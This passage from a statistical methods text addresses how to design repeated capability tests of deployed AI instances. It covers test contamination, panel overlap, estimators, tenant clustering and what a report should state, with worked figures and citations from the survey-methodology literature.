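$$\sqrt{\frac{0.005+0.001-0.004^2}{1{,}000}}\approx0.24\text{ percentage points}.$$

This experiment takes 2,000 tests, the same as the comparison with first-time instances, but it is about as precise as ten independent rounds of that comparison. This is because instances on the same side of the threshold in both versions no longer contribute any error.

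Even so, 1,000 pairs may not be enough. The tester can expect about five instances to be above the threshold only with the traces and about one to be above it only without them. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.22 for that result. For 80% power, the tester needs about 2,900 pairs. The expected split is then about 15 to 3, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

With the noisy test discussed earlier (1% false passes and 10% misses), the standard error with 1,000 pairs rises to 0.54 points, and the measured effect shrinks to 0.36. Retesting each passing instance on a new copy lowers the standard error to 0.37 points but also reduces the measured effect to 0.32. More runs per instance would help further.

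The experiment above measures the traces soon after the test. In a real panel, owners use their instances for three months between tests, and some traces may fade or become harder to find. To allow for this, the tester could save two copies of an instance in round 1, one with the test and one without, and then give both the same record of what the owner did during the quarter. This requires the owner's permission. It is only an approximation, because the owner wrote the messages in that record in reply to the original instance, and a copy might have answered differently.

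The tester can run the longer version on instances still in the panel and use the copies without traces to estimate $U$, the share that survey researchers can't observe. This separates contamination from dropout without assuming that dropout works the same way in both rounds. If 3.4% of the retested instances are above the threshold, compared with 3.1% of their copies without traces and 3.0% of comparable first-time instances, contamination accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the 0.4-point gap and dropout for 0.1.

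The result can also correct the published share. If half of a sample of 2,000 has taken the test before and the traces add 0.4 points to that half's share, the measured share is 0.2 points too high. The 0.2-point correction has a standard error of 0.12 points, so subtracting it raises the standard error of the share from 0.38 to 0.40 points, assuming an error-free test.

### When the bias cancels

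A tester who only needs to measure change may not need a correction. According to Krueger and colleagues, Bailar argued in 1975 that estimates of month-to-month change are unbiased if each rotation group's bias adds the same amount to the true figure every month. The sample must also contain the same mix of first-time and retested units each time.

Suppose that in a panel with half overlap, an earlier test adds 0.4 points to the retested group's measured share. The true share rises from 2% in round 2 to 3% in round 3. Half of the sample in each round has taken the test before, so the tester measures 2.2% and 3.2%. Both measurements are 0.2 points too high, so the measured rise of one point is still correct.

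Other ways of combining the same data don't have this property.

| Estimate | True value | Expected estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in round 3, simple average | 3.0% | 3.20% | +0.20 points |
| Share in round 3, composite estimator with $k=1/3$ | 3.0% | 3.33% | +0.33 points |
| Change, simple difference | 1.0 point | 1.00 point | none |
| Change, retested instances only | 1.0 point | 1.40 points | +0.40 points |
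| Change, weighted by precision | 1.0 point | 1.17 points | +0.17 points |

The instances in both rounds took the test for the first time in round 2 and the second time in round 3, so their measured change includes the full effect of having taken it before. The composite estimator adds part of that change to the old average, so it includes a larger share of this effect than the simple estimator does. Its bias would cancel in a comparison of two later rounds if the weights and the effect stayed the same.

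The precision-weighted difference gives the retested instances 71% of the weight. The comparison between the departing group and the new one has the opposite bias, but its 29% of the weight is too little to offset all of the contamination. A bias of 0.17 points almost exactly cancels the precision gained by weighting, so the typical total error is about 0.41 points for both the weighted and the simple difference. If contamination is worse than this, the simple difference is the better choice.

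Gross flows are not protected in this way, because the tester can measure them only in instances tested twice. In the example, the share newly above the threshold would appear to be about 1.9% instead of 1.5%. Ahn and Hamilton describe the same problem in the unemployment data. In a fixed group of people followed over time, more seem to leave unemployment than enter it, partly because the measured rate falls with each interview.

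The mix of first-time and retested instances takes several rounds to become constant. Every instance is new in the first round, so even the simple difference between rounds 1 and 2 would be 0.2 points too high in the half-overlap panel. Under the 2-2-2 pattern, the mix is constant from the sixth quarter onwards. In a fixed panel, every instance takes the test for the first time in round 1 and for the second time in round 2, so the first measured change contains the full bias. Later changes are unbiased only if further tests have no additional effect. Attrition can also change the mix, but the tester can prevent this by giving each group the same weight every round, however many of its members remain.

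The effect must also add the same amount each time. Krueger and colleagues cite 1986 work by Solon, which showed that estimates of change are biased if the effect multiplies the true figure. Solon's data also contradicted the assumption that the effect adds a constant amount. Suppose retested instances are above the threshold 20% more often than they should be. The measured shares would be 2.2% and 3.3%, a rise of 1.1 points instead of 1.

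Either pattern is possible for AI instances. If traces lift a fixed fraction of the instances below the threshold above it, the effect is almost constant, because nearly the whole fleet is below the threshold. If they lift only instances that were already close, the effect could grow as the fleet improves and more instances get close.

US unemployment data show that the cancellation can work well but can also fail over time. The average of the first, second, third and fifth rotation groups has a correlation of 0.998 with the official rate, so the two move almost together although their levels differ. But the bias has grown over several decades. Between 1976–1980 and 2009–2013, average unemployment rose 2.0 points among people in their first interview, from 7.3% to 9.3%, but only 1.5 points among those in their eighth, from 6.8% to 8.3%.

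An AI product could change that much in a day. A new base model might be better at finding and using notes from an earlier test, or a new memory system might start saving conversations that the old one ignored. If either change raised the effect on the retested half from 0.4 to 0.8 points, the simple difference would show a false rise of 0.2 points in that round. To check whether the effect has changed, the tester should rerun the two-copy experiment on the same archived states whenever the provider replaces the base model or the memory system, which is also when people are most likely to want to know whether the fleet has become more capable.

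## Choosing a design for a given fleet and budget

Retesting makes an estimate of change more precise but can bias it. Testers can compare designs by their *root mean squared error*, the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias. For an unbiased estimate, this equals the standard error.

### How much contamination a panel can tolerate

Suppose an earlier test pushes an extra $B$ percentage points of instances over the threshold. A full panel's first measured change is then too high by $B$. Fresh samples avoid this bias, but their variance is larger by twice the covariance between an instance's two scores, divided by the sample size. The two designs do equally well when

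$$B=\sqrt{\frac{2\,(a-p_1p_2)}{n}}.$$

The covariance in the invented fleet is 0.0144, so with 2,000 tests a round, the break-even bias is 0.38 points, equivalent to fewer than eight instances in the whole panel. With 10,000 tests a round, it is 0.17 points.

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not bias, so the panel's bias $B$ matters more as the number of tests grows. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 tests cuts the standard error from 0.49 to 0.22 points for fresh samples and from 0.32 to 0.14 for the panel. If $B$ is 0.3, the panel has the smaller total error with 2,000 tests (0.44 against 0.49), but fresh samples have the smaller total error with 10,000 (0.22 against 0.33).

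The table gives the root mean squared error of the measured change, in percentage points, with 2,000 tests a round. Rotation is steady once every round has the same mix of first-time and retested instances.

| Design and estimator | $B=0$ | $B=0.3$ | $B=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Full panel, first comparison | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Half overlap, simple difference, first comparison | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
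| Half overlap, simple difference, steady rotation | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Half overlap, weighted by precision, first comparison | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Half overlap, weighted by precision, steady rotation | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

When $B$ is unknown, the simple difference under steady rotation is the safest choice because a stable bias cancels out. The full panel returns to 0.32 in later comparisons if further tests have no additional effect, but if every test adds another $B$, the same bias recurs each round.

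These figures assume that $B$ is stable, that nobody joins or leaves, and that contamination doesn't alter the covariance. The last assumption matters little, because counting the extra crossings that contamination causes would only raise the full panel's largest error from 0.68 to 0.70.

The root mean squared error weights overestimates and underestimates equally, but this kind of contamination always pushes the estimate up. Suppose the exceedance share stays at 2%, with 0.5% of instances crossing in each direction. At the break-even bias of 0.38 points, a full panel of 2,000 would show a statistically significant rise about 30% of the time, compared with 2.5% for fresh samples. To keep that rate below 5%, $B$ would have to be under about 0.07 points. A tester whose findings could delay a product's release should therefore not rely on the break-even figure alone.

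### Enrolment and retest costs

Enrolling an instance means getting the owner's consent, arranging access and, in a copy test, making the first copy. A retest mostly takes computing time. Surveys of people give mixed evidence on the relative costs. Nijman and colleagues cite experience from a long-running US income panel suggesting that a repeat interview costs 60 to 80% as much as a first one. *The use of cohort vs repeated cross sectional sample survey data* (1995) also found it cheaper to follow the same people in surveys on breast cancer screening. But Kolenikov and Angeles expect following people to cost more, because some move and others tire of taking part. *Cohort versus cross-sectional design in large field trials* shows that follow-up costs and selective dropout can outweigh the precision gained by following the same people. An AI provider can find an instance again by its account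 number, so retests are probably cheaper unless owners want payment to stay enrolled.

Kolenikov and Angeles show that, without bias, the best overlap for measuring change between two rounds is either complete or zero. If the correlation is 0.6, a full panel is better unless testing one instance twice costs more than 2.5 times as much as testing two different instances once each.

With contamination, the best overlap can be partial. Suppose a first test, including enrolment, costs three times as much as a retest, and the tester can afford to test 2,000 new instances in each of two rounds. The table shows the overlap that minimizes the total error of the simple difference in the first comparison.

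| $B$ | Best overlap if all tests cost the same | Best overlap at three to one | Tests per round at three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 100% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 0.3 points | 80% | 82% | 2,750 |
| 0.4 points | 45% | 54% | 2,440 |
| 0.6 points | 20% | 28% | 2,200 |

In these examples, cheaper retests raise the best overlap by less than ten percentage points, so the amount of contamination matters much more than the price difference.

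The relative price of first and repeat tests matters more once rotation is steady and a stable bias cancels. If a first test costs three times as much as a repeat test, the money for 2,000 fresh instances a quarter pays for 3,000 tests if each instance stays for two quarters, 4,000 if it stays for four, and 4,800 if it stays for eight. The standard error of the simple difference falls from 0.49 points with fresh samples to 0.34, 0.26 and 0.22. The longest possible stay is best on these figures alone, but long stays also increase conditioning and nonresponse, so Nijman and colleagues set a maximum in advance. In their calculations, either the longest or the shortest stay allowed was usually best.

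Their results also show that, at three to one, fresh samples can't be the best choice for any purpose if the correlation is below 0.5. A low correlation makes a retest almost as informative as a new instance, and the retest is cheaper. At the invented fleet's correlation of 0.6, fresh samples could still be best for a long-run average.

### A consumer assistant that allows copying

If the provider can make faithful read-only copies, earlier tests don't change the users' instances, and churn becomes the main limit on overlap between rounds. In the earlier fleet of 100,000, 20,000 instances left between rounds and 30,000 joined. A representative sample of 2,000 in round 2 would include about 545 joiners, leaving room for 1,455 of the 1,600 panel members still in the fleet.

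The tester should therefore use an overlap of about 73%, with permanent random numbers to choose which instances join and which older members leave. A maximum stay of eight quarters would be reasonable, because only about one instance in nine would reach its eighth test at this rate of turnover.

The precision-weighted difference is the wrong estimator here because it gives extra weight to stayers, whose capable share rose by 1.0 point while the fleet's rose by only 0.5. The tester should estimate the capable share separately for stayers, leavers and joiners, and weight each group by its size in the provider's account records. If three quarters of the capable stayers remain capable and nobody refuses, the standard error of the fleet's change is 0.32 points, compared with 0.47 for fresh samples.

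This design would still detect the half-point rise only about 35% of the time. For 80% power, the tester would need about 6,400 copies a quarter. If that is too expensive, the tester should report changes over a year as well as over a quarter.

Some users will refuse further tests. The tester should replace their instances with others from accounts of similar age and use, and check whether the replacements score differently from the remaining panel members. The tester should also include some unchanged archived states in each round, and run every new base model on the previous round's archive.

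A systematic difference between copies and live instances should force a change of design. To check for one, the tester could compare 500 pairs from outside the panel when the series begins and again after major product changes. If the copy and the live instance fall on different sides of the threshold in six or more pairs, always in the same direction, the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05. The tester should then find out which kinds of instance are affected, such as those that depend on connected apps, and test them live until copying works for them.

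### An enterprise product with 800 tenants

Suppose 120 of the 800 tenants, with 15% of all members, forbid copying. Leaving them out would be simpler but could bias the result, because companies that forbid copying may have unusually capable agents working on confidential material. If the exceedance share rose from 2% to 3% among members of tenants that allow copying and from 4% to 8% among members of tenants that forbid it, the share for the whole product would rise by 1.45 percentage points, but a tester who left out the second group would report a rise of 1 point.

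A tester could sample 2,000 members by selecting 200 tenants and taking ten members from each, with more from the largest tenants. The tester selects tenants in proportion to their size, 170 from those that allow copying and 30 from those that don't. Any tenant with at least 0.5% of all members is in every round.

In tenants that allow copying, the tester uses copies to follow the same members. Each tenant stays in the sample for eight quarters, so about 21 of the 170 leave each quarter, and the overlap between consecutive quarters is 87.5%. The tester replaces members who leave the company with new ones drawn at random.

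The 30 tenants that forbid copying need live tests, which may leave traces in their shared memory. The tester should divide the 120 into four groups and test one group each quarter, so that each tenant has a year between tests and this part of the sample has no overlap from one quarter to the next. The few tenants too large to rotate need a live test every quarter, and the tester should report their results separately.

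When a group returns, the tester keeps the tenants but draws new members. Downey and Kenny (2024), in *Repeated sampling of different individuals but the same clusters to improve precision*, analyse this design for clusters such as hospitals or communities. They compare it with drawing new clusters each time. If $m$ is the number of people per cluster and $r$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters, new clusters multiply the variance of the estimated change by

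$$1+\frac{m\,r}{1-r}.$$

With ten members per tenant, the factor is 1.5 at $r=0.05$ and 2.1 at $r=0.1$, so keeping the same tenants makes the yearly comparison considerably more precise.

Kolenikov and Angeles conclude that reusing clusters hardly helps unless there are only about 20 of them. This appears to be mistaken, because their formula divides the gain by the number of clusters times a variance that shrinks as clusters are added, so the number of clusters should cancel out. Downey and Kenny's simulations with 100 clusters also show a large gain, but their model assumes that each cluster's difference from the average stays constant, and they warn that the sample may stop being representative if clusters appear, disappear or change size. The tester should therefore add new tenants and update the weights every quarter.

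The tester calculates the quarterly change separately for the two kinds of tenant and combines the results with weights of 85% and 15%. Precision weighting is suitable where copies prevent contamination, and it need not produce the mismatch between published shares and published changes described earlier. Mehran and Fallah Mohsenkhani (2011), in *Optimal weighting and overlap for composite estimation in repeated surveys*, adjust the shares in both rounds using the change among the retested units. In the earlier half-overlap example, a weight of 0.21 on this adjustment turns 2.0% and 3.0% into 2.04% and 2.96%, which differ by 0.92 points, the same as the precision-weighted change. The drawback is that the tester has to revise the previous quarter's share.

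The variance of an estimate of change is lowest with full overlap. Mehran and Fallah Mohsenkhani call an overlap of one half optimal for estimating change, but that is the overlap at which their method improves most on the simple difference, reducing the variance by about 18% at a correlation of 0.6.

If $r$ is 0.05 and members of a tenant change independently of each other, the standard error of the product's quarterly change is about 0.38 points. It rises to 0.39 if 12% of tenants also cancel each quarter.

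The main danger is that members do not change independently, because one new shared skill could lift a whole company over the threshold. Murray (1995), in *Design and Analysis of Community Trials*, reports a similar problem in the Minnesota Heart Health Program, a large community trial where correlations within communities over time were much larger than planned and greatly inflated the standard errors. The tester should calculate standard errors from the differences between tenants' results and not apply McNemar's test to members as if they were independent.

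If the changes of members in the same tenant had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 0.38 to 0.54 points, and the tester should then sample more tenants and fewer members from each. With five members from each of 340 tenants that allow copying, the standard error would be 0.46. The extra contracts and security reviews would make this more expensive, so it is better to measure the correlation with 200 tenants first.

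### An agent that allows only live tests

Without copies, the tester can't run the two-copy experiment and may not know $B$ for years. Half overlap with the simple difference is then the best choice, because its standard error of 0.41 points doesn't depend on $B$ once rotation is steady. Each instance takes the test in two consecutive quarters and then leaves the panel for good. Every round uses a new form of the test, and neither the agent nor its owner learns the result.

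The tester can avoid the biased first comparison by testing 1,000 instances one quarter before the series starts. In the first official round, these instances take the test again alongside 1,000 new ones. Half of every official sample has then taken the test once before, so a stable bias cancels out of every published change, including the first. This requires 1,000 extra tests.

The published share, which averages the two halves, is too high by half of $B$, so the tester should also publish the share among first-time instances. That second figure is free of contamination but has a standard error of 0.54 points when the share is 3%.

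More complex estimators are risky here. *An Evaluation of Design-based Properties of Different Composite Estimators* (2018) compared methods on simulated labour force data with and without rotation group bias. The type of composite estimator used in the US Current Population Survey was very sensitive to the bias. A regression-based alternative was less affected, but it performed only about as well as the direct estimate when the bias was present. The simple difference is easier to explain and performs almost as well.

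The main check is to compare the scores of retested and first-time instances with similar use. After eight rounds, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.19 points. If the average gap exceeds about 0.54 points, the tester should switch to fresh samples, because a product update that removed or doubled a bias that large would distort the measured change by at least 0.27 points, enough to cancel the advantage of half overlap.

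In a round that introduces a new base model or memory system, the tester should add 1,000 new instances and compare all 2,000 first-time instances with the 1,000 from the previous round, because the gap in a single round is too imprecise to show whether $B$ has changed. This increases the standard error to 0.58 points, but a change in contamination can't make capability appear to rise.

Bias can be a reason to redesign a survey, as it was when the US Census Bureau changed its monthly trade surveys in 1997. Cantwell describes how the surveys used to ask firms for their sales in the two most recent months. Firms tended to report lower sales for the month just ended than other firms reported for that same month when asked a month later.

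Two tests per instance reveal little about how long capability lasts. The tester could get longer histories by copying the Minnesota trial, which ran new cross-sectional surveys alongside a group of people it followed over time. To limit the effect of repeated testing, it contacted about half of the group after two years of the programme, the other half after four and everyone after seven. An AI tester could retest one small group after a year and another after two, and keep their results out of the published share. A yearly interval may also help with retention. Van de Pol guessed, with little evidence, that people are least likely to drop out of a panel if interviews are about a year apart.

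### What a report should state

If a report gives only the rise in share from 2% to 3% in a panel of 2,000, readers can't judge how reliable the rise is. The standard error could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.50 percentage points, depending on how many instances fell back below the threshold. Readers can calculate it if the report also gives the counts. For example, if 30 instances were above the threshold both times, 30 were newly above, 10 had fallen back and 1,930 were below both times, the standard error is 0.32 points. Readers can also use these counts to repeat McNemar's test.

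The other details in the table let an outsider check the sources of error that the counts don't reveal.

| What the report should state | What an outsider can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Fleet size, inactivity limit and excluded accounts in each round | Which instances the share describes |
| Numbers invited, enrolled and tested, with reasons for losses | Whether selective dropout could explain the change |
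| Who drew the sample and when the provider learned the selection | Whether the provider could have prepared particular instances |
| Threshold, test version, grader and error rates | How many of the reported crossings may be false |
| Live or copied, read-only or learning, and what each copy lacked | Which capability the test measured |
| Versions of the base model and memory system | Whether an update happened between rounds |
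| Planned and actual overlap, with separate results for first-time and retested instances | Whether earlier tests may have biased the change |
| Separate results for stayers, leavers and joiners | Whether instances improved or the mix of users changed |
| Estimator and weights, with the simple difference alongside | How much the result depends on the method |
| Number of tenants and the correlation within them | Whether the standard error is realistic |
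| Estimated contamination with its standard error, or a statement that it is unknown | Whether it is below the break-even bias |

A provider may have to withhold some of this, such as the results of a single large tenant, because they could identify the company. It could give those figures to an outside auditor and publish the combined result. The test items should also stay private if later rounds will reuse them.

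Before the first round, the tester should publish the rule for changing the design. Otherwise, the tester could blame an unwelcome rise on contamination and switch to fresh samples, but keep the panel when the result is reassuring. When the design changes, running the old and new versions side by side for at least one round lets readers see how much of the change in results comes from the new method.
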